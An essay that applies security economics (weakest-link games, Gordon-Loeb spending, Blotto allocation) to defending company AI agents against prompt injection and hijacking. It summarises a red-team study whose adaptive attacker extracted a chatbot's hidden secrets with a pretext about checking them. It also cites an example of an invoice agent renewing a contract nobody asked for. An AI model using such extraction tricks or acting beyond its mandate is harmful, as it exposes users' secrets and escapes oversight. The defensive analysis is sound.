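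When security depends on the weakest link, identical parties do not underinvest if they can count on one another. Ten such customers would each choose 3.00 units of effort, which is also the social optimum. An extra unit of effort by everyone brings the group ten times the benefit it brings one customer, but it also costs the group ten times as much.

Real parties have different security costs, so adding parties makes a weakest-link system less secure. Suppose that each party has 20 at stake and that unit costs are spread evenly between 1 and 3. One party alone reaches 90% security on average. Among nine parties, the lowest cost will be about 1.2 and the highest about 2.8, because a larger group is more likely to include both very low and very high costs. Under total effort, the party with the lowest cost provides the effort and security rises to 94%. Under weakest link, the party with the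 highest cost determines the level, and security falls to 86% even in the best equilibrium.

In 2008, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang pointed out in *Secure or Insure?* that large groups have a further weakness. If each player has a small chance ε of doing nothing, perhaps through carelessness, the chance that at least one of *N* players does nothing is 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. When ε is 1%, that is about 10% for ten players, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. Under weakest link, one such player is enough to undo everyone's work, so players who suspect that someone will slip have little reason to keep spending. A company has the same problem internally when its departments each set up their own agents, all with access to the same records.

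### Protecting or limiting the loss

In Varian's model, a party can only make a breach less likely. Grossklags and colleagues add a way to make it less costly, which they call self-insurance. Their usual example is a backup. Each player's payoff is

*M* − *pL*(1 − *s*)(1 − *H*) − *be* − *cs*.

A player starts with *M*. An attack comes with probability *p* and costs *L* if nothing stops or softens it. The player chooses a level of protection *e* and a level of self-insurance *s*, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs *b* and full self-insurance costs *c*. Here *p* and *c* have different meanings than in the earlier formulas. The shared protection *H* is the average, lowest or highest of all the players' *e*, depending on the rule. Self-insurance, such as backups, helps only the player who has it.

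For a company with AI agents, self-insurance might mean keeping copies of its files where no agent can delete them, or holding payments for a day so that staff can cancel a bad one. Neither helps much with stolen data, because a company can't make a leaked file secret again. Some measures provide both protection and self-insurance. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of disconnecting a computer from the network, and taking away an agent's access to a system is similar.

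Because *e* enters the formula in a straight line, a player under total effort wants either all of it or none. Full protection costs *b* and raises the average by 1/*N*, which saves the player *pL*/*N*. It is therefore worth paying for only if

*pL* > *bN*.

Suppose an attack would cost each firm an expected $100,000, while full protection costs each firm $15,000 and full self-insurance costs $60,000. With ten firms, each firm's protection saves it only $10,000, so none protects. They all buy self-insurance instead, for a total of $600,000, although they could have stopped the attacks completely for $150,000.

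With five firms, each firm's protection saves it $20,000 and costs $15,000, so universal protection is an equilibrium. Universal self-insurance is also an equilibrium, because a firm that protects alone pays $15,000 and still faces $80,000 in expected losses, while self-insurance costs $60,000. At these prices, a firm does better with protection than with self-insurance only if at least two of the other four are protecting. Self-insurance would have to cost more than $95,000 to rule out the equilibrium in which every firm self-insures.

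The condition is much harsher than anything in Varian's version, in which the party with the highest ratio always contributes some effort. The difference comes mainly from *H* being an average. An extra firm that contributes nothing leaves Varian's sum unchanged, but it lowers an average and so reduces everyone's protection. An average suits cases where an attacker wants to take over most of a group of machines one by one, an example from Grossklags and colleagues, while a sum suits a group looking for flaws in one shared product.

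At the same prices, a firm under weakest link is better off self-insuring whenever it expects the least protected firm to be below about 47% of full protection. A companion paper by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, lets the players' costs and losses differ (the "agents" of the title are players, not software). It finds that one player for whom self-insurance is cheaper than protection is enough to rule out full protection by everyone. A firm with excellent backups might be that player. It could recover easily if a hijacked agent deleted its files, and so spend little on prevention, even if its partners' systems are connected to the same agent and they have no backups.

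In the best-shot case, identical players can have an equilibrium with protection. *Secure or Insure?* concludes that they cannot, because as soon as one player protects, the others stop, and once all have stopped, each wants to protect again. This is true if all the players always do the same thing. But suppose that one firm protects and the others do nothing. The protecting firm pays $15,000, and would face $100,000 in losses or $60,000 in insurance costs if it stopped. The others pay nothing and lose nothing. No firm gains by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it exists whenever protection costs less than both the expected loss and self-insurance. The companion paper finds an equilibrium of this kind when the players differ, but presents it as a contrast to the case of identical players. Identical firms do, however, lack an obvious way to decide which of them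 protects.

Firms that can't settle who goes first might each protect with some probability. A firm will leave the choice to chance only if the risk that none of the others protects is exactly 15%, so that doing nothing costs the same $15,000 on average as protecting. With two firms, each protects 85% of the time, and neither does about 2% of the time. With ten firms, each protects only 19% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 12%. In a related result, Grossklags and colleagues find that if firms start from random levels of protection and keep responding to one another, the chance of ending up with a single protector falls toward zero as the group grows.

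They conclude that, of these three rules, a central planner helps most under best shot. The planner would name one firm to do the work and let the rest save their money. Likewise, a company wastes money by making every team run its own full set of defenses if one good defense would protect them all.

### Which rule fits an AI agent

When agents have the same access, their combined security is close to a weakest link. Suppose the imaginary company gives each of twelve departments its own email agent, and all twelve can search the same customer records. At $20 per attempt, a thief can send an injection to all twelve for $240. If eleven departments have set up their agents carefully and one has not, the records are about as safe as that one agent. This no longer holds if the agents have access to different things, because a breach in one department then leaves the others unharmed. If the thief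 also wants only the easiest victim, the situation becomes a weakest-target game, in which the parties have quite different incentives.

The minimum can even overstate security. If each of the twelve agents has a 5% chance of giving in, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 46%. The minimum is right only if the agents tend to fail together, as they might if they all run the same model with the same instructions.

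Several checks on one action come closest to a best shot, since a thief has to get past all of them. An email agent's model might refuse the injection, a filter might catch it, or an employee might decline to approve the outgoing message. How close this comes to a true best shot depends on whether the checks fail on the same attacks. Suppose one check misses 10% of injections and another misses 5%. If the first misses everything the second misses, 5% get through and the first check adds nothing, as in a true best shot. If their failures are independent, only 0.5% get through. In the formula *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*), that is the same as adding the two efforts, 2.30 and 3.00, so independent checks follow total effort.

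Real checks fall in between. Anthropic's probes, for example, stopped most but not all of the attempts that Fable 5.1 had let through in the adaptive coding test. Two filters built on similar language models would probably share more weaknesses than a model and a fixed rule that forbids sending mail to outside addresses. An attacker can look for wording that gets past both filters, but wording has no effect on the rule.

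When firms pool their monitoring, the security they share depends roughly on the sum of their efforts. If several firms run the same agent and report suspicious messages to the vendor, each report adds to what the vendor knows, and it doesn't much matter who sent it. The sum overstates the benefit when two firms report the same injection. The testing game between Firm A and Firm B also depended on total effort. Varian's model implies that the firm with the most at stake will do most of the reporting, and that the total will not grow as more firms join.

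How the vendor's and the customer's efforts combine can depend on the type of attack, even for the same agent. An injection succeeds only if it gets past the vendor's hardening and the customer's access limits still allow the attacker to do something harmful, so each party's effort backs up the other's. With stolen credentials, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts, the two parties are in a weakest-link game when both hold keys to the same data, because the thief can steal the keys from whichever party guards them less well.

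Most companies therefore have a mixture. The companion paper by Grossklags and colleagues gives an example from networking, where protecting a connection between two computers is a weakest-link problem until both machines are well defended. After that, an attacker may turn to the routes between them, and because he has to block every route, the problem becomes a best shot. Hirshleifer suggests another mixture, which ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight and larger ones less. Equal weights produce total effort, and putting all the weight on the smallest produces weakest link.

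Suppose the higher effort in the vendor and customer's game counts for just a quarter, because attackers do not always find the weaker of two defenses. Doing nothing is then no longer an equilibrium, since the customer's first unit of effort costs 1 and is worth 20 × 0.25 = 5 to it even if the vendor does nothing. The parties still match each other's efforts, but the worst equilibrium now gives an 80% chance of no breach instead of 0%, and the best still gives 90%. The total collapse possible under weakest link therefore depends on the attacker always finding the weaker defense.

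For a company with several agents, a reasonable first approximation of security is to add up the effort in the independent checks around each agent, then take the lowest total among agents with access to the same data. Suppose a support agent and a purchasing agent can both open the customer records. The support agent has 3.8 units of effort around it, counting its model's training and a filter, while the purchasing agent has only the 2.3 units that come with its model. Another unit makes the records safer only if it goes to the purchasing agent, where it raises the chance of no breach from 90% to 96.3%. More effort there keeps helping until that agent also has 3.8 units.

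## How should one organization divide its defensive budget?

When two agents can open the same records, the next dollar should go to the one that has received less defensive effort. A company also has to decide how much to spend in total and how to divide it among agents, staff and servers. A standard model of security spending covers the total. Dividing it takes a different model, in which an attacker compares all the ways in and picks one.

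### How much to spend in total

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company protecting one set of information. With no further spending, a breach happens with probability *v* and costs the company *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), which they call the breach function. The company chooses *z* to maximize

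(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) · *L* − *z*,

the loss it avoids minus what it spends. At the best level of spending,

−*L* · ∂*S*/∂*z* = 1,

which means that the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money brings it all the way to zero.

Suppose an email agent has a 50% chance of causing a $400,000 breach this year, for an expected loss of $200,000. If every $50,000 spent removes 63% of the remaining risk, as a unit of effort did in the vendor and customer's game, the best amount to spend is $50,000 × ln 4, or about $69,000. This lowers the risk to 12.5% and the expected loss to $50,000. Reducing the loss further would cost more than it saves.

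The company in this example spends 35% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of breach functions, the optimal spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. It is usually lower. If the same 63% reduction cost only $10,000, the company would spend about $30,000, or 15%. If the reduction cost more than $200,000, the company would do best to spend nothing.

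Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves that the ceiling holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, meaning that no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov proved the same thing independently. The argument is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best spending *z*\*. The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, so it removes a share 1/*R* of what is left. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so

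*R* ≤ *vL* · e^(−*z*\*/*R*).

Multiplying both sides by *z*\*/*R* gives *z*\* ≤ *vL* · (*z*\*/*R*) · e^(−*z*\*/*R*). For any number *x*, *x* · e^(−*x*) is at most 1/e, so *z*\* is at most *vL*/e.

The 37% ceiling can fail when money can remove a risk completely. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs breach functions for which the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. For example, if a $190,000 measure eliminates a $200,000 expected loss and nothing cheaper helps, the company should buy it. Taking away an agent's right to send mail is a measure of this kind, so a company shouldn't reject it just because it costs more than 37% of the expected loss.

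The most vulnerable system does not always deserve the most money, either. In one of Gordon and Loeb's families, *S* = *v*^(α*z*+1), protection becomes very expensive as *v*, the initial chance of a breach, approaches 1. With a potential loss of 10 and α = 1, a company should spend nothing if *v* is below about 3%, because the system is safe enough, or above about 89%, because improvement costs too much. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) also gives a more vulnerable system less money, but for a different reason. Its example is an imaginary manufacturer that protects 20 groups of databases in steps of $1 million. The first few million are assumed to do more good where vulnerability is high, so a $100 million group with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million.

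If nearly every injection works on an agent's model, a little spending on defense might help a great deal or hardly at all. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families matches any real system. Published tests of agents don't settle the question, because they measure how often attacks succeed, not how that rate falls with each dollar a customer spends.

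The original model also holds the threat constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lets attacks arrive in bursts, which might fit a week when many criminals try the same new injection technique. Neither version helps a company whose attacker will target the staff instead once the agent becomes too difficult to exploit.

### Three ways into one company

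Suppose a company has three entry points, and a thief gains 100 from any of them. All figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Entry point | Attack cost | What the company pays to raise it by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 10 | 2 |
| Staff | 40 | 1 |
| Software | 100 | 0.5 |

The thief sees these attack costs and takes the most profitable way in. With no defensive spending, he goes through the agent and earns 90. Software is the cheapest to improve, but improving it does nothing because he wouldn't attack it anyway. Raising the cost of attacking staff does nothing at first for the same reason.

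The first 60 should therefore all go to the agent, which raises its attack cost by 30, to 40, the same as the staff's. After that, the thief would target the staff if the company spent money only on the agent, so the company has to raise both attack costs together, at 3 for each increase of 1. A budget of 150 leaves 90 after the first 60, enough to raise both from 40 to 70.

| Budget | Spent on agent | Spent on staff | Agent's attack cost | Staff's attack cost | Thief's best profit |
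|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 180, divided | 140 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 180, all on the agent | 180 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 240 | 180 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Deterrence, which makes every attack unprofitable, costs 240. If a company spends 180 on the agent alone, attacking the agent is unprofitable, but a thief can still earn 60 by fooling an employee. The company could have held the thief's profit to the same 60 by spending only 60.

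The general rule is to raise the most profitable entry point until it ties with the next, then raise both, then bring in the third when they reach it, and so on until the money runs out. When prizes differ, the company should equalize the thief's profits and not his costs. To hold his profit at or below *t*, it must spend

*k* × (prize − attack cost − *t*)

on each entry point where the bracket is positive, with *k* the price of raising the attack cost there by 1. If the prize in the example rose to 120, the company would have to raise software too, and deterrence would cost 220 + 80 + 10 = 310.

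Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns. In this example, every step at a given entry point costs the same, but returns still diminish because the thief's profit falls by 1 for every 2 spent before the tie and by 1 for every 3 spent after it.

### Is a partial defense worth buying?

Taken literally, the example gives the company reason to spend either 240 or nothing. If it spends 150, a thief can still earn 30 and will attack, and the breach will hurt the company as much as if it had no defenses. Spending 150 makes sense only if thieves have a better option than earning 30.

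Suppose a breach would cost the company 200. If thieves have no other opportunities, deterring them costs more than the breach, so the company should spend nothing. If they could earn 30 elsewhere, the company can deter them by spending 150, so it should. If they could earn 90 elsewhere, they already leave the company alone, so it should spend nothing. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, find the same pattern in a more general model, where the best defense does not steadily rise or fall as the attacker's outside option becomes more valuable.

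Real thieves differ in what else they could be doing, so each step in the table probably deters some of them. A company therefore needs to know something about its attackers before it can say whether a half-sized budget is worth the money.

### How much do wrong numbers matter?

A company can only guess the attack cost of its agent. Suppose it spends 150 based on the table's figure of 10, but the true cost is 30. Attacking the agent then costs 90 and attacking the staff costs 70, so a thief can earn 30 through the staff. With the right figure, the company could have limited the thief to about 17. If the company instead believes 30 when the true cost is 10, the thief earns 37 rather than 30. Both mistakes are small compared with spending all 150 on the agent, which lets the thief earn 60 through the staff.

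A mistake about the price of hardening does much more damage. If raising the agent's attack cost by 1 takes 10 and not 2, the 120 in the plan raises that cost only from 10 to 22, and the thief earns 78. Spending the whole 150 would still leave him 75. This is a realistic worry for a customer, because the vendor does most of the hardening and added filters often fail against adaptive attacks. At such prices the company may get more from reducing what the agent can reach. The assumed price of hardening staff is doubtful too, since training did little to change what employees at the San Diego hospitals clicked on.

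People also misjudge probabilities in a systematic way. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, use a formula from behavioral economics in which a perceived probability is

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^α),

where α = 1 means accurate judgment and smaller values mean more distortion. At α = 0.5, a 1% chance feels like 12% and a 90% chance feels like 72%. A manager who judges this way sees less difference between the weakest way in and the others than there is. Abdallah and colleagues show that such a defender can divide a budget in a way that leaves the company's assets more vulnerable than they need to be.

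Their model also improves on the three separate entry points by treating an attack as a path of steps. Each step has its own chance of success, and the attacker takes the path with the highest overall chance. With exponential breach functions, spending adds up along each path and the organization's security depends on its weakest path, as with agents that share records. Two paths can share a step. For example, if the thief wants a bank transfer, he may have to get past the payments desk whether he starts with the agent or with an employee.

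Money spent on a stage that both attack routes share defends against both. Suppose the company can add a check at the payments desk that raises the cost of attacking through either the agent or the staff, at 1.5 per step. Deterrence then takes 90 steps and costs 135, compared with 240 for hardening the two routes separately. The check also remains useful if the company has misjudged which route is weaker.

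### When the weakest link is unknown

A company can learn which entry point is weakest by seeing which one attackers use. Böhme and Moore (2010) build this into a model they call the iterated weakest link. A defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a defense against each. The defender knows what the defenses cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack costs the attacker. The attacker knows the attack costs and in every round uses the cheapest attack that makes a profit. The defender can then fix that weakness before the next round.

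Böhme and Moore compare a defender who has one chance to buy defenses with one who can buy more later. In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, and each successful attack causes a $25,000 loss. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, and each further one costs $1,000 more.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defenses bought at the start, later fixes allowed | Rounds with an attack |
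|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who must decide everything at once buys an extra defense when uncertainty is low, but gives up when it is high because he has so little idea where to spend. A defender who can wait buys fewer defenses at the start and suffers some attacks, but he spends his money where it turns out to be needed. At an uncertainty of 1, his return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for the defender who can't wait. So a company that suffers a preventable breach has not necessarily made a mistake.

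British banks went through several of these rounds. After they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases made without the card. Many banks then started deploying devices that check PINs for online payments as well.

Waiting for an attack to show which defense to fix is cheaper than fixing them all now only if the attack does limited damage and the company notices it. Suppose that either the agent or the staff is the weak link, with equal odds, and that fixing either costs 60. Fixing both now costs 120. Waiting for an attack and then fixing the right one costs 60 plus the damage, so waiting is better if the damage is below 60. If the company notices only half of all attacks, it will suffer two on average before it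 acts, so each must do less than 30 of damage for waiting to be better.

Waiting to add defenses is easier to defend for mistakes that show up quickly and that staff can undo, such as a wrongly closed support ticket, than for theft. A hijacked agent can leak confidential files without its user noticing, and the leak can't be undone. The case for waiting also depends on counting only the company's own losses. Böhme and Moore note that customers and others may suffer when a defender waits, which could justify government action.

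A company can also pay to find out which link is weakest. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated model to include spending before a system goes live, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's cost. In the example with two possible weak links, a test that reliably identified the weak one would be worth up to 60 if an attack did a lot of damage, because it would save the company from fixing both. If an attack did only 40 of damage, the test would be worth 40, because the company could learn the same thing by suffering one attack.

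Such a test doesn't keep its value for an AI agent. Böhme and Moore's defender learns something permanent from each attack, but a company that switches to a new model has to learn again. Suppose the company has brought agent and staff to 70 each, and then a new attack method or a worse-behaved model lowers the agent to 30. The thief's profit rises from 30 to 70, and the company has to spend 80 on the agent before its earlier spending on staff does any good again. A better model could also raise the agent to 90 at no charge, and then every further dollar should go to staff. A budget fixed for three years can't adjust to such changes, so it makes more sense to hold some money back and to test the agent again with each model release and each new kind of attack.

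### When breaches differ in what they cost

Bier and colleagues drop the equalizing rule's assumption that the company loses the same amount whichever way the thief gets in. In their model, if an attack on target *i* succeeds, the defender loses *d*ᵢ and the attacker gains *a*ᵢ. The attacker knows both amounts, but the defender knows only how likely different values of *a*ᵢ are. The defender sets the chance *p*ᵢ that an attack on each target succeeds. The attacker sees those chances and strikes the one target with the highest *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

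Hardening one target therefore makes an attack on the other more likely, and a target can be too secure. Suppose a hijacked support agent would cost the company 20 and a hijacked payments agent would cost it 200. Attacks on the payments agent succeed 10% of the time. Half of the attackers would gain equally from either agent, and the other half would gain twice as much from the payments agent.

| Chance that an attack on the support agent succeeds | Which agent thieves attack | Company's expected loss per attack |
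|---|---|---|
| 30% | All attack support | 6 |
| 15% | Half attack support, half payments | 11.5 |
| 5% | All attack payments | 20 |

Hardening the support agent more than triples the company's expected loss, even if the hardening costs nothing. If the company also cuts the payments agent's rate to 2%, every thief goes back to the support agent and the expected loss falls to 1. A company that starts with the easiest agent to fix can therefore make itself worse off until it fixes the other.

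This argument depends on the attacker striking only one target. An attacker who emails injections to both agents at once doesn't have to choose between them, so hardening either one helps. The support agent's loss of 20 also excludes harm to customers, so a company that kept it weak as a decoy would be protecting its own money by putting customers' data at risk.

In the same model, it can be right to leave a target undefended, particularly when the budget is small and the targets differ widely in value. The case is stronger still when there are many targets. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, an earlier report on the same research, explains that if a defender can't tell which of *N* equal targets an attacker prefers, each has a 1/*N* chance of being the one attacked, while the cost of protecting each stays the same. Suppose hardening an agent costs 5 and a breach through any agent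 costs 200. Hardening only some agents moves the attacker to the others. If hardening all of them would stop the attacker, it is worth doing for up to 40 agents, but a company with 100 would spend 500 to save 200.

Bier suggests that the defender can concentrate on a few targets that are much more attractive than the rest, or make attacks harder in general. A company with 100 agents could harden the three that can move money and send all the other agents' requests through one shared check, whose cost doesn't rise as agents are added. Limiting dangerous access to a few agents also helps, because in the model a company has little hope of protecting itself if every agent is worth attacking.

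Bier and colleagues also find that one central defender does better than several separate ones. If each department pays for its own agents and cares mainly about its own losses, each has a reason to spend more on defense than its neighbors so that thieves target them instead. Bier calls the result a "security race", in which departments together spend more than the company as a whole would choose. Departments that share the same records have the opposite problem and spend too little, and a company could easily have both problems. In either case, someone responsible for the total loss should set the budget.

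### When the attacker cannot see the defenses

So far we have assumed that the attacker sees how the company divided its money. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studies a defender who divides resources among several sites before an attacker chooses where to strike, and finds that the equilibrium is always simple. Bier and colleagues go further and conclude that the defender prefers the attacker to see the allocation, because visible protection steers him away from the most damaging targets. Their result assumes that the defender can divide protection as finely as he likes and that each addition helps less than the one before. Bier's counterexample is armed marshals on passenger flights. A marshal can't be divided among planes, so it helps to keep secret which planes have one.

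The usual model for hidden allocations is the Colonel Blotto game, which Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace to Émile Borel in 1921. Two players with fixed budgets simultaneously divide them among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In the classic version, each player tries to win as many contests, or as much total value, as possible. Security problems often fit a weakest-link version, in which the defender loses if the attacker wins even one contest.

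Suppose a company has three people each day to review payment requests, which arrive in two queues, one from its AI agent and one from employees. A thief has two units of effort. If the thief spends both on one queue, a false request gets past one reviewer but not two. If the thief spends one on each queue, a false request gets through only where nobody is reviewing.

If the company always puts two reviewers on the agent's queue and one on the employees', a thief who knows or guesses this sends everything through the employees' queue and always succeeds. Permanently swapping the two numbers just moves him to the other queue. If the company instead tosses a coin each morning to decide which queue gets the second reviewer, the thief succeeds half the time if he puts two units in either queue and never if he puts one in each. He can't do better than 50%, and the company can't lower his success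 rate further with three reviewers a day, because he can pick a queue at random and send everything through it.

The company randomizes because any fixed division of too few reviewers leaves one queue weaker, and a thief who needs only one success will look for it. The thief concentrates his effort on one randomly chosen queue because spreading it would leave him too weak everywhere. The company can announce that it uses a coin flip, as long as the thief doesn't see the result.

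A company can do better still by varying the total number of reviewers from day to day. Paarporn and Marden describe a variant called the General Lotto game, in which a budget has to balance only on average. The company could put two reviewers on each queue on three days out of four, chosen at random, and none on the fourth. It still pays for three reviewers a day on average, but the thief succeeds only 25% of the time. This works only if he can't tell which days have no reviewers, and a company would have to be very confident of that before leaving both queues unreviewed.

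For AI agents, randomizing suits defenses that are scarce and hard to see from outside, such as human review of outgoing payments or a specialist's hours of testing. A filter that costs little per message should check every message. Random review also protects much less against an attacker who can retry without penalty. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being caught, he needs two attempts on average to succeed. Random review helps more if the company suspends the agent after catching one false request, so that the attacker can't try again that day.

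## Should it harden the agent, limit its access or deploy it less?

Deterring every thief in the example with three entry points cost the company 240, and 180 of that went on hardening its AI agent. Suppose the company instead takes away most of the agent's access. The prize for hijacking it falls from 100 to 10, and the company loses 50 in output because staff have to take back some of the work. Hijacking the agent still costs a thief 10, so he no longer profits from it and the agent needs no extra hardening. Staff still need 60 of hardening, so deterrence now costs 50 + 60 = 110.

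The company could also stop using the agent. The table compares the choices if the agent's output is worth 120 and a breach would again cost 200.

| Choice | Value of agent's output | Defensive spending | Breach losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 120 | 0 | 200 | −80 |
| Harden agent and staff | 120 | 240 | 0 | −120 |
| Restrict agent, harden staff | 70 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Remove agent, harden staff | 0 | 60 | 0 | −60 |

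Hardening alone still costs more than the breach would, but restricting the agent makes deterrence worth its price.

Restricting the agent is better than hardening it until the lost output reaches 180, the cost of hardening. (If the agent is worth only 120, the company would remove it before losing that much.) The agent's attack cost has to rise by 90, so this limit is 90 times the price of hardening per step. At a price of 10, the limit is 900. At a price of 0.5, it is only 45, and the company should harden the agent.

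A company can also remove access in stages. Each reduction of 1 in the prize saves 2 of hardening, so the company should keep removing access as long as this loses less than 2 of output for each 1 taken off the prize. Suppose that ending the agent's right to email outsiders lowers the prize from 100 to 40 and loses 20 of output. That saves 120 of hardening, so the company should do it. If closing the agent's access to old mail would then lower the prize to 10 but lose another 80 of output, it would save only 60 of hardening, so the company should leave that access open and harden the agent instead.

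Restricting the agent's access is also safer if the company has underestimated how easily outsiders can hijack it. A thief with an injection that works almost every time gains at most 10 from the restricted agent but almost 100 from the hardened one, so the 180 spent on hardening is wasted.

### How long hardening lasts

The price of 2 assumes that each payment reliably makes the agent harder to hijack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations of defenses with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in the hidden instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker running on the same model made ten attempts per round, rewrote the most successful ones and switched to new approaches when it got stuck. One request for a script containing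 the chatbot's instructions got only a fragment of them. When the attacker added that the script needed the real secrets to check whether they were properly hidden, the chatbot revealed nearly everything.

| Defense | Round in which the chatbot revealed nearly everything |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
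| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| Filtering the output | Never, in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Never, in 500 rounds |

Lasting 277 rounds means withstanding about 2,770 attempts. At roughly ten cents each, the price assumed earlier for the swarm's queries, those attempts would cost the attacker about $277.

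The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks and conclude that security boundaries belong in application code. The test is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the scoring program looked for the same kind of exact text as the filter, so a reply that got past the filter was unlikely to count as a leak. A chatbot could have leaked a token undetected by spelling it backwards, and Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded or reworded secrets would escape detection.

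The ninth configuration combined all the defenses except the output filter. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. A single secret counted for 0.30, so no secret got out word for word. Layers of imperfect defenses did much better than any one of them, even though most relied on the model to protect itself. Screening the user's messages relied partly on fixed code, yet it failed first. Code worked well on the output because it only had to look for a short list of strings, whereas users can ask for those strings in countless ways.

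Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, tested only attacks made in a single message typed directly into the chat. They did not test injections in outside material or agents with tools, and they switched off Gemini's safety filters. An agent's harmful output also usually isn't a known string. A payment to a thief looks just like a payment to a supplier, so code can stop it only if it has a rule about who may receive money.

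### Which access to take away

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a test for setting such limits. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends mail has all three. Its owner could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it out of the real inbox, or have a person approve messages to anyone not on a trusted list. If a job needs all three at once, Meta says someone should supervise the agent.

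Keeping out strangers' mail makes an attack harder, because the thief must first take over a trusted sender's account. The other two limits reduce what the thief can gain, but the rule doesn't measure by how much. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, although Meta's original diagram labeled any two "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent that reads web pages and posts to a company's public account could publish a thief's text without seeing any private data. An agent that reads strangers' invoices and the company's accounts but can't send anything could give its user the wrong bank details, and the user might pay. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the outcomes the rule doesn't prevent.

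Evoke Security (2025), a security firm, objects that the rule limits what agents can do and moves the burden to users, who often fail. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. This is more likely when a person has many requests to approve. If an agent drafts 200 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, a reviewer spends 100 minutes a day and will probably start to skim. If only the ten messages to new outside addresses need approval, the checking takes five minutes. Approval therefore works best for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money or disclosing files.

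Approval comes too late to prevent some harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that an agent that needs approval to send a message may already have read a sensitive record, which it might disclose in some other permitted way. OpenAI suggests judging an agent by the most serious thing it can complete before someone else has to decide. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount might both be within the agent's limits, so a spending limit wouldn't stop the renewal, even though nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task, with the affected system checking for itself whether the agent may act.

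### Separating decisions from outside text

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent read outside text but keeps that text from determining which actions the agent takes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example that could come from a request to tell Bob about a 3 p.m. meeting. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program, which ordinary software runs. The program reads a channel of messages, has a second model find Bob's address in them, and sends the note to that address. The second model has no tools, and the planning model doesn't see its answer, so an injection in the channel can't add a step to the program.

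An injection can still make the second model return the thief's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks these records and allows or refuses the call. A policy against sending notes to addresses found in untrusted text would stop the theft, but it would also block the note when the address really was Bob's, and the user would have to supply the address.

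*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that relies on similar records but lets the agent decide step by step. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether an outsider could have written it and who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent's model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. If the agent reads the variable's contents, FIDES treats all the agent's later decisions as untrusted and refuses any consequential action that results.

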